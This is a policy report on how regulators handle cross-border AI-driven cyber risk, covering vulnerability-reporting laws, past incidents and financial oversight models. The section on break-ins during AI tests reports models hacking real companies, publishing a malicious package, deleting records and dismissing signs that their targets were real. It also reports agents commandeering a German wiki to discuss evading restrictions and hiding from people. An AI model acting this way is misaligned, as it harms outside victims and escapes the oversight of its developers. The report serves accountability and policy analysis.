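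The Act covers most connected hardware and software, from home routers to operating systems. A maker must deal with vulnerabilities for as long as it expects people to use the product, and at least five years unless the product's useful life is shorter. It must also give people a way to report flaws, and keep each security update available for at least ten years. Importers may not sell a product if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules, so a maker without a European office can still lose its European customers.

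These repair duties start on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround, and it must also warn affected users.

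According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker reports once, through a platform that ENISA runs, to a national cyber response team. That team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. A company with no base in the EU reports in the country of its representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, distributor or group of users. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that the duty continues after a maker stops supporting a product, and that even a media report can trigger the reporting deadline.

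### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose an American AI developer's model finds a flaw in a device that lets hospital staff log in from home. The dates in this example are invented.

| Day | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw | Nothing, because the AI developer does not make the device |
| 10 | The developer privately tells the maker | No report to any authority; from December 2027, a repair |
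| 40 | Criminals find the same flaw and break into a clinic | Nothing until the maker learns of it |
| 45 | The maker gets reliable evidence of the break-in | Early warning by day 46, fuller notice by day 48, a warning to users |
| 60 | The maker releases a fix | Final report by day 74 |

It may be day 46 before any authority hears of the flaw. By then the maker has known about it for 36 days, and criminals have been using it for six.

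The gap comes from the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the definition, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A working exploit in an AI developer's laboratory does not meet this definition, even if a criminal with a similar model could quickly write the same one. It is also unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a real company during its developer's own tests is a "malicious actor".

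Anyone, including an AI developer, may report other flaws voluntarily. But the national teams may deal with mandatory reports first, and a developer that has found thousands of flaws may choose not to report any of them.

If the maker released its fix on day 35, before any attack, it would have nothing to report that day, even though attackers could still strike hospitals that were slow to install the fix. TechTarget describes the reporting duty as excluding flaws patched before exploitation. But the Act has no express exception for later attacks on customers who have not updated, so a maker that learns of such an attack should probably report it.

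### China's two-day rule

China requires reports much earlier. Three government bodies issued rules on product vulnerabilities in July 2021, which took effect that September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). Vendors must pass all vulnerability reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, as summarised in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists a two-day deadline. In the hospital example, the ministry would know by day 12.

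A European agency with the same 34-day lead could find out which hospitals have the device, tell them to restrict remote logins, and watch for break-ins. It could not repair the device, so the lead helps only if the agency warns people. Each warning also gives attackers a hint about where to look.

The main danger is that the Chinese government uses the flaws itself. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that China controls several hacker groups and could hand them the reports immediately, according to B2B Cyber Security. Its experts suspected that attackers were already using previously unknown flaws from the ministry's database. The government has an obvious motive to allow this, but it is hard to prove because an attack looks the same whether the hacker found the flaw or read about it in a government file.

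Europe's store is less attractive to thieves than China's because it consists mainly of flaws that some attacker already knows, while China's includes flaws that nobody has used yet. The European early warning also requires very little technical detail. However, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the platform an "extraordinary target" because makers will often report flaws before a fix exists.

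National teams can delay passing on a sensitive report, under conditions that the Commission set in a separate regulation. In particularly exceptional cases ENISA receives only an outline. One permitted ground is that sharing would harm the member state's essential interests, though the maker has to raise it. ENISA can recommend that the national team share the full report but cannot order it to. A government that wanted to keep a flaw for its own spies might be able to use these exceptions, at least if the maker cooperated.

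Frontier models strengthen the case for reporting software flaws to regulators early, and also the case against it. Early knowledge of a flaw is more valuable when an exploit takes only hours to write, but a central store of flaws becomes a more valuable target as AI finds more of them. The Chinese rule seems too broad for Europe to copy, because a central list of everything that Anthropic and its partners have found would be dangerous to lose and slow to read.

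A narrower duty could cover serious flaws that have a working exploit and that the maker expects to take more than, say, 30 days to fix. The maker would report the product, the urgency and any temporary protection, but not the flaw itself. In the example, the hospital could then have restricted remote logins a month before the criminals arrived. A thief who stole the reports would still learn which products to search for flaws, which would help anyone using a frontier model. The duty would be worth having only if agencies acted on the reports quickly.

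### Duties on essential services

Once the fix exists, the hospital has to install it. The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for operators in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and food. Operators must manage risks to their networks, limit the effects of incidents and report significant ones, giving a first warning within 24 hours. Authorities can fine the most important operators up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

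NIS2 takes effect through national law, and member states had until October 2024 to pass the necessary legislation. In July 2026 the European Commission was still calling on them to do so "as a matter of urgency". It also urged operators to install fixes faster, and said applying fixes was a greater challenge than releasing them. As with banks, a legal duty doesn't provide the engineers to do the work, and hospitals have more trouble than banks paying for them.

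Britain's equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not yet law. The bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would update the country's existing rules for essential services. According to Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), it would extend them to data centres, designated critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December.

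The bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. Unlike the European duty on product makers, it would cover incidents at operators and their suppliers, but it would also include significant security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. In October the AI minister said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government was also considering how operators could identify and report near misses. Reporting near misses would provide earlier warnings, but they would still come later than the day a model finds a flaw.

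Operators will probably wait a long time for the details even after the bill passes. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, notes that many of the reforms need secondary legislation, and compliancehub.wiki (2026) does not expect them to take real effect until about 2028. In November, a House of Lords committee said the bill lacked necessary security standards and asked ministers to widen it (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

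The British government could repair its own software without waiting for the bill. Narayan said that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Foreign governments could do the same with whatever models they can get, and they would need only the developer's consent.

In October the government also proposed a clause aimed at AI companies. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise them if they refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model. Smith worries that such rules will slow British access to new models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld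 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

Britain would still struggle to enforce an inspection in California. It has more control over the energy company and could press the company to stop using the model, giving the developer a commercial reason to cooperate. But the connection depends on a British operator using the model. If only criminals in Britain used it, there would be no such operator, so the clause would be weakest where the attacker and the victim share no supplier.

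### The people who maintain free software

Much of the software that these laws are meant to fix belongs to no company. The Commission's action plan cites a 2026 industry report that found open-source code in 98% of codebases and a high- or critical-risk vulnerability in about 80% of those in critical industries. Volunteers maintain many of these open-source components in their spare time. In October, according to Smith, somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

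The Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duties on companies that sell products containing open-source code. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, must report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development. ENISA's page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* treats this duty as still to come.

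Sharing fixes should help, but it may also create more work for the people who maintain shared software. If forty router makers run the same AI model over the same free library, its two maintainers could receive forty reports of one flaw, with several incompatible fixes. Someone has to check these fixes, because a bad one would end up in every product that uses the library. Regulators cannot solve this with a shorter deadline, because overworked volunteers can stop maintaining the library.

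The Commission plans to match important projects with sponsors who can offer skilled people or AI tools, starting with a pilot in late 2026. It has also promised a competition to develop AI that helps repair software, since AI currently finds flaws faster than it helps to fix them. Paying maintainers would probably protect more hospitals than another reporting duty would, and it would protect hospitals outside Europe too.

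### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For biological capabilities, regulators can also intervene at the supply of DNA. A model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, but its user still needs the physical material, and one way to get it is to order custom-made DNA from a company. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A refusal stops the order regardless of which country's model gave the advice or whether the model's weights are open.

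Screening has been largely voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. In 2024 the White House adopted a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published non-binding guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen and would also cover machines that let laboratories print their own DNA.

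Screening can fail even where suppliers do it. In a test published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed many toxin genes that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Mandatory screening therefore needs regular tests by outsiders, because suppliers may otherwise formally comply and still ship dangerous orders.

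A national screening rule for DNA suppliers also leaves customers free to order from abroad. Canadian scientists who rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, in a project made public in 2017, bought the DNA from a German company. A country can require its own laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, and can let foreign suppliers sell there only if they screen. But somebody planning an attack will ignore the first rule, and the second is hard to enforce because customs officers are unlikely to recognise a few drops of DNA in a parcel.

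Even perfect border control would not protect a country, because an attacker could order DNA from a careless supplier abroad, make a virus there and infect people everywhere. A country that screens DNA orders therefore still depends on suppliers in countries that do not. Repairing a hospital's network, by contrast, makes that hospital safer whatever other hospitals do.

### What hardening cannot reach

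Hardening works best for software that somebody still maintains and that users can update. It fails, or works only partly, where the maker has gone out of business or the machine is too important to switch off for an update. A power company may have to isolate old equipment instead, which protects it only until an intruder gets inside the network. Updates also do not stop attacks that exploit no software flaw, such as a convincing message, written by a model, that gets an employee to hand over a password. Extra login checks can limit the damage in that case.

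DNA screening likewise controls only one supply, synthetic DNA. It does not stop an attacker from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory, or AI from helping the attacker grow and spread it. Regulators can secure laboratories and prepare vaccines, but they cannot protect a population within days the way a security update protects software. Keeping these kinds of biological help from attackers therefore matters much more, and for that a foreign regulator still has to deal with the developer.

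## What do past cross-border cyber incidents show about who is warned and who is harmed?

A hospital can fix a security flaw in its network before an attack only if someone warns it or the maker of its software. Whoever finds the flaw first decides whom to warn, and in the largest cases of the past decade, the finder was usually in a different country from many of the people at risk.

### WannaCry

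The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had an exploit called EternalBlue that used a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker take over another machine over a network without a password. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

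Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for that flaw. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used the exploit to spread from machine to machine, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a security researcher activated a kill switch that evening. England's National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, although it was not the specific target.

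The attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. It also infected 603 other health organisations, including 595 doctors' practices, according to a summary of the auditors' findings by the security company Tripwire. Hern (2017) reported in the Guardian that the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,500 appointments and that five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. The NHS had directly counted only 6,912 of the cancellations. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

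The hospitals had 59 days between Microsoft's fix and the attack. The NHS's technology body sent alerts in March and April telling them to install it. The health department had received a warning about cyber attacks on the NHS a year before the attack, but the National Audit Office found that the department did not formally respond with a written report until July 2017. The auditors thought basic security would have prevented the damage, so the NSA's secrecy was not the immediate cause. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had years to install the fix before the Shadow Brokers published anything.

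Money also affected who could prepare. In March, Microsoft gave a fix for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only to customers who paid for extended support. Other XP users had to wait until WannaCry was spreading. The British government had let its central support contract lapse in 2015. The lapse probably made little difference to the NHS, since most of its infected machines seem to have run Windows 7, for which the fix was free.

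Six weeks later, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that began in Ukrainian accounting software and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it reach machines whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix.

### How Washington decides whether to reveal a flaw

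The US government makes these decisions through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five business days to object. If the agencies cannot agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reconsiders each secret flaw every year.

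The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. It also considers American companies and foreign relations, but under the charter the foreign relations question covers only the harm to the United States if others learned that it had known about the flaw. A board member could point out how many British hospitals use the product, but nobody on the board is responsible for protecting those hospitals.

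No foreign government has a seat on the US board that decides whether to disclose software flaws. A foreign member would learn which products the NSA can break into, and could use the same flaws itself or warn the NSA's targets, who might include its own ministers. The charter allows the US government to tell allies about a flaw at a classified level, but an allied spy agency may be unable to pass the warning on to a hospital, and may have its own reasons for keeping it secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs a similar process, also without foreign members.

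Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works. The US intelligence director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The office did not report how many flaws the government kept secret.

A flaw that an NSA analyst found with Mythos Preview should go through this process. If Anthropic's own engineers found the flaw, the company would decide whom to tell, and the process would apply only if they handed the flaw to the government.

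### Meltdown and Spectre

Companies made that decision in 2017 about flaws in most of the world's processors. On 1 June, a Google security research team told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws, now called Meltdown and Spectre. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. A wrong prediction leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read another program's data, such as passwords. This was especially serious for cloud companies, whose customers share machines.

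The companies kept the secret for 216 days. They had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and press reports forced them to publish on 3 January.

By then Microsoft and Amazon had been preparing for months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and Arm later told a US Senate hearing that it had notified customers in China. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. Intel explained to members of Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Researchers in Graz and Dresden knew earlier because they had found Meltdown independently, but it is unclear whether any European cyber agency did.

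Intel had a practical reason for telling its customers first, since a company like Lenovo could test an update for its laptops and a government agency could not repair a chip. But this does not explain why Joyent, a smaller American cloud company with the same problem as Amazon, found out along with the public. Early notice could also have helped public bodies. A government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which received none, at first advised people to replace their processors and then had to withdraw the advice.

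American politicians worried that Chinese companies might have passed the secret to the Chinese government before the US government knew it. Alibaba called the idea baseless, and no public evidence supports it. The episode does show that a business relationship with Intel mattered more for getting early warning than being Intel's home government. A foreign country could get early notice if it had a large company on its territory that was willing to break a confidentiality agreement.

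Project Glasswing followed much the same pattern in 2026, because many of its first partners were large technology companies that could repair widely used products. This time, however, the home government, the United States, was also among the first to know.

Nobody has publicly documented a large attack that used Meltdown or Spectre, so it is difficult to say who was harmed by the late warning. The main problems were slower computers and rushed repairs. Intel had seven months to prepare, but on 22 January it told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made machines restart unexpectedly.

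### Sanctions three years later

The European Union first used its cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, in response to WannaCry, NotPetya and other attacks. It listed Chosun Expo, a North Korean company, for supporting WannaCry, and a unit of Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. The EU froze any assets they had in Europe and banned Europeans from giving them money. It also listed six people and a Chinese company over the other attacks.

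The EU sanctions came more than three years after the hospitals lost their computers, and almost two years after the United States sanctioned Chosun Expo. Annegret Bendiek and Matthias Schulze, in a 2021 study of the EU's cyber sanctions for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, found that identifying the attackers took a long time and relied on intelligence from NATO partners. EU governments also had to approve the sanctions unanimously.

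The asset freeze probably cost its targets little, because a North Korean front company and a Russian spy unit are unlikely to keep much money in Europe. It did not visibly deter them. Ukraine blamed the same Russian unit for an attack that shut down its largest mobile network, Kyivstar, in December 2023, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. There might have been more attacks without the sanctions, but nobody can measure that. The sanctions did at least put the EU's accusation on record.

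The EU took no action against the NSA for keeping the flaw secret and then losing the exploit. Taking action would have meant confronting the US government, whose intelligence the EU needed.

### The break-ins during AI tests

In some 2026 incidents, AI models from several American developers themselves broke into real systems while the developers, or companies working for them, were testing the models.

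| Developer | What its models entered | When | How it came to light | Victim's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four incidents | From January | Anthropic searched its test records | Not public |
| Meta | Another company's service | Not public | Meta confirmed it in August | Not public |
| Google | Three companies' servers | May | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September | Not public |
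| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face went to the FBI; OpenAI disclosed it | United States |
| OpenAI | DseWiki, a site for programmers | May or June | Outside researchers found it in August | Germany |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open.

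In one incident, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database of real records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's web application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

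Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and quickly began contacting the victims, three days later. But the earliest break-ins dated from April, so at least one victim had gone nearly three months or longer without a warning. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to contact the third.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an outside review, and disclosed it in September. The victims waited at least six months to be notified. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected.

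The company also changed its view of what had happened. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It also reported that the model in the database case had deleted records, which its July account had not mentioned. A regulator that stopped investigating after the first report would have missed both the new conclusion and the deletion.

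Meta disclosed much less. It said a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had let a model exploit a flaw in "a third-party service" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google's case also involved Irregular. Google confirmed it in September, about four months after the break-ins, and the models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

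### Were any of the victims abroad?

Nobody outside the companies can say how many victims were outside the United States. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify the organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The fifteen systems that ran the Python package could have been anywhere. The location of the tests is also uncertain, because Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). If Irregular ran some of the tests from Israel, Israeli authorities might have more power over them than any regulator in a victim's country.

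The clearest foreign case is that of a German wiki used by OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed only to read the site, but they found a way to write to it and used it as a message board. Reuters reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, writes that some of the messages discussed how to get around the agents' restrictions and hide from people. Benton adds that OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September and said it was working on a framework for when to disclose such cases. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had warned the people who run the wiki.

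On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but would not say when OpenAI filed it. The date matters because the AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI had also told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026).

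The Commission, Europe's AI regulator, has done more in response than any other foreign authority, though so far it has mainly asked questions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems. Stanciuc reports that in October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking among other things whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. It still had to ask this more than two months after Anthropic's disclosure.

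There is less sign of action elsewhere. In August it was unclear whether any police force or regulator had opened an investigation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute notified the people and platforms affected by its own tests, in which models had also attacked real targets. It could do so because it had run the tests and held the records, neither of which is usually true of a foreign regulator.

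Some victims discover an intrusion without a warning from the developer. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own test, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. But Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff. A small firm or a volunteer who runs a wiki is less likely to notice an intruder, and may ignore an email from a stranger saying that an AI model has broken in.

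A developer should therefore tell the victim and the national cyber agency in the victim's country at the same time. The agency could find the right person to speak to and check whether the same attack had reached others nearby. It could also keep the victim's name secret, which would answer the main objection to publishing a list. This would have been most useful for the organisation that Anthropic could not reach in July.

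### How well do the comparisons fit?

EternalBlue was a single exploit, and a machine with Microsoft's fix was safe from it. A model can keep producing exploits for new flaws. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install any fix. One leaked exploit, published on the same day as the fix, puts the hospital at risk for 60 days, and then the danger is over. Now suppose attackers use a model to produce a new exploit against the hospital's software every 30 days, each on the day the fix comes out. The average number of usable exploits is the repair time divided by the interval between exploits:

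60 ÷ 30 = 2

The hospital always has two unpatched vulnerabilities, even if it installs every fix. If it cut its repair time to 15 days, it would still be at risk half the time. A single warning would have been enough in 2017, but a hospital facing such a model needs a steady supply of warnings and the staff to act on them.

In other ways, a model is easier to control than a leaked exploit. A developer can cut off an attacker's access as long as the model's trained parameters have not leaked, whereas nobody could take EternalBlue back from the people who had downloaded it. The developer can also let hospitals use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The NSA could not have let hospitals do this with a secret exploit without revealing it.

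Companies kept Meltdown from the public for 216 days, but that is a poor guide to how long they can keep other flaws secret. Three separate teams had found Meltdown by the end of 2017 without the help of AI. If many people have AI models that are good at finding flaws, someone else will probably find a serious one well before 216 days have passed. A small group of companies can still prepare a repair in private, but the longer they take, the more likely attackers are to be using the flaw already when everyone else hears about it.

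In the accidents during tests, unlike in WannaCry, nobody meant to attack the victims, and the models that Anthropic described in July used fairly basic methods. The accidents also left a much better record, since Anthropic could read every step its models had taken, but it did not look for break-ins of this kind until a competitor disclosed one. A foreign regulator with any influence over a developer could ask it to check these records while a test is running. In Anthropic's case, that might have cut the delay from months to hours.

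## How have financial regulators gained power over firms based abroad?

No foreign regulator had the power to order the search that Anthropic made of its own test records in July 2026. Financial regulators have had the same difficulty for decades with auditors, clearing houses and banks that keep their records in another country. In several cases the regulators eventually succeeded, usually because they controlled something that the foreign firm or its customers needed.

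### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many of those companies are foreign, so the PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions. China kept it out for more than a decade, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). The inspectors needed the auditors' working papers, which show how an auditor checked a company's figures, but Chinese authorities invoked state-secrets laws, among other objections (DLA Piper, 2022). In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted inventing about $300 million of sales.

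Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Each year the PCAOB would decide whether China was obstructing its inspections. If it found obstruction three years in a row, American exchanges would have to stop trading the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. Congress cut the period to two years at the end of 2022. The penalty fell on the auditors' clients, which wanted American investors' money and had influence in Beijing.

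China signed an agreement in August 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out what the board meant by complete access:

- it alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities;
- inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need;
- they can interview anyone who worked on the audit.

The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms. It deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. On 15 December, almost exactly two years after the law, the board declared that it had complete access. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

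Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, said the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created (PCAOB (2022)). She had an interest in praising Congress, but her claim is supported by the poor results of a 2013 agreement on sharing documents, which carried no threat of delisting.

Under this pressure, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York exchange. A mass delisting would have hurt the American shareholders whom the law was meant to protect. It took the board until July 2025 to bar a Hong Kong firm, and fine it $75,000, for its work on Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

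China could still withdraw its cooperation. The board reassesses its access every year, so the risk of delisting can return (Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022)). In October 2026 the board's new chairman watched inspections in Shanghai while Washington increased its scrutiny of the agreement (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)).

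### The EU and London's clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract and pays one of them if the other defaults. If a large one failed, many banks could fail too. LCH, in London, clears most of the world's euro interest-rate swaps, contracts that banks use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. The European Central Bank (ECB) tried to make large euro clearing houses move to the euro area, but the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the ECB lacked the power. Brexit then threatened to put LCH outside EU law.

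The EU gained power over foreign clearing houses by setting conditions on their access to European banks. These banks have to clear many of their contracts, and they may do so at a foreign clearing house only if the EU recognises it. Under a reform that the Commission proposed in 2017 and the EU adopted in 2019, a foreign clearing house that is important to Europe's financial system must accept supervision by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, to keep its recognition. It must agree in writing, unconditionally, to hand over any document within three working days of a request and to let ESMA onto its premises. It must also supply an independent lawyer's opinion that this agreement is enforceable in its home country.

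An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. A foreign company can normally refuse inspections, but here it must give up that right before it can serve EU customers. ESMA also works with the Bank of England, which remains LCH's main supervisor, so the inspections do not cause conflict between governments.

The 2019 reform also allowed the EU to refuse recognition to a clearing service that was too important to leave abroad. In December 2021 ESMA found that three services at LCH and another London clearing house, ICE Clear Europe, posed substantial risks to the EU. But it advised against withdrawing recognition because the costs to the EU would outweigh the benefits. European banks would have had to move huge numbers of contracts and then trade in a smaller, more expensive market, while their competitors stayed in London.

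The Commission has repeatedly extended its permission for European banks to use clearing houses in London, currently until June 2028. Since June 2025, the largest European users have had to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU and put some of their trades through it. The EU got documents and inspections within about three years of the proposal, but after nine years it still cannot easily use its strongest sanction.

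### Central banks and SWIFT

SWIFT carries the messages that banks use to order payments from one another. It is a cooperative owned by its member banks, with its head office near Brussels. Because it takes no deposits, it needs no banking licence, so central banks elsewhere could not threaten to revoke one. Even the National Bank of Belgium had little formal power over it.

Since 1998 the Belgian central bank has led joint oversight of SWIFT with the other central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies. It has an agreement with SWIFT and separate ones with each of the other central banks. The central banks can read SWIFT's internal documents about security, question its managers and make recommendations. The Belgian central bank calls its main tool "moral suasion", meaning persuasion by an authority that the company does not want to offend. SWIFT has good reason to be careful,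 because its owners and customers are mostly banks that the same authorities supervise. In 2012 central banks from more countries, including China and India, began receiving some of the information through a wider forum.

This oversight did not prevent the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Thieves broke into the bank's badly protected computers and used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to transfer nearly $1 billion. Most of the payments failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. SWIFT's own network was not breached, and its customers were responsible for their own security.

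SWIFT announced a Customer Security Programme that May and published 16 mandatory controls the following year. Every customer had to declare by the end of 2017 whether it met them, and 89% did so on time. Customers could ask to see one another's declarations, and SWIFT could report any customer without one to its supervisor. The declarations were self-assessments at first, but SWIFT later required independent checks.

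SWIFT could set security rules for some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories because they all needed its network. No central bank could have done so. A frontier developer has similar power over its customers and could require every company with access to a hacking model to protect its accounts, even in countries with no AI law. Regulators can begin persuading a company quickly and with few resources, but SWIFT acted only after a theft had embarrassed it.

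### Who was responsible for BCCI?

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and many of its senior managers were in London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Luxembourg's supervisor was formally responsible for the group but could see very little of it, because almost all the business took place in other countries. A supervisor in any of those countries could inspect the local branch and find its books in order while the group hid its losses elsewhere.

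Supervisors from several countries formed a joint group in the late 1980s, but it had no powers of its own. The supervisors closed the bank together in July 1991, after its auditors had reported massive fraud. Creditors claimed more than $10 billion, and liquidators recovered much of it over about two decades.

A year after the closure, the Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from the main financial centres, issued four minimum standards. A capable home supervisor should oversee each international bank as a whole. The home and host supervisors should both agree before the bank opens in a new country. The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. If a host country finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it may restrict the bank or keep it out.

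The standards are not a treaty, but countries wrote similar rules into their laws. The United States had already done so in December 1991, when Congress required most foreign banks to be well supervised in their home countries before they could open a branch. The branch needed a local licence, and the host country used that requirement to ask about the whole banking group, not just the branch.

This division of duties depends on the home supervisor doing its job. In 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed after taking deposits from about 300,000 savers in Britain. It operated there through a branch, under European rules that left most of the supervision to Iceland, and Britain could not simply have refused it entry.

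### Technology suppliers under DORA

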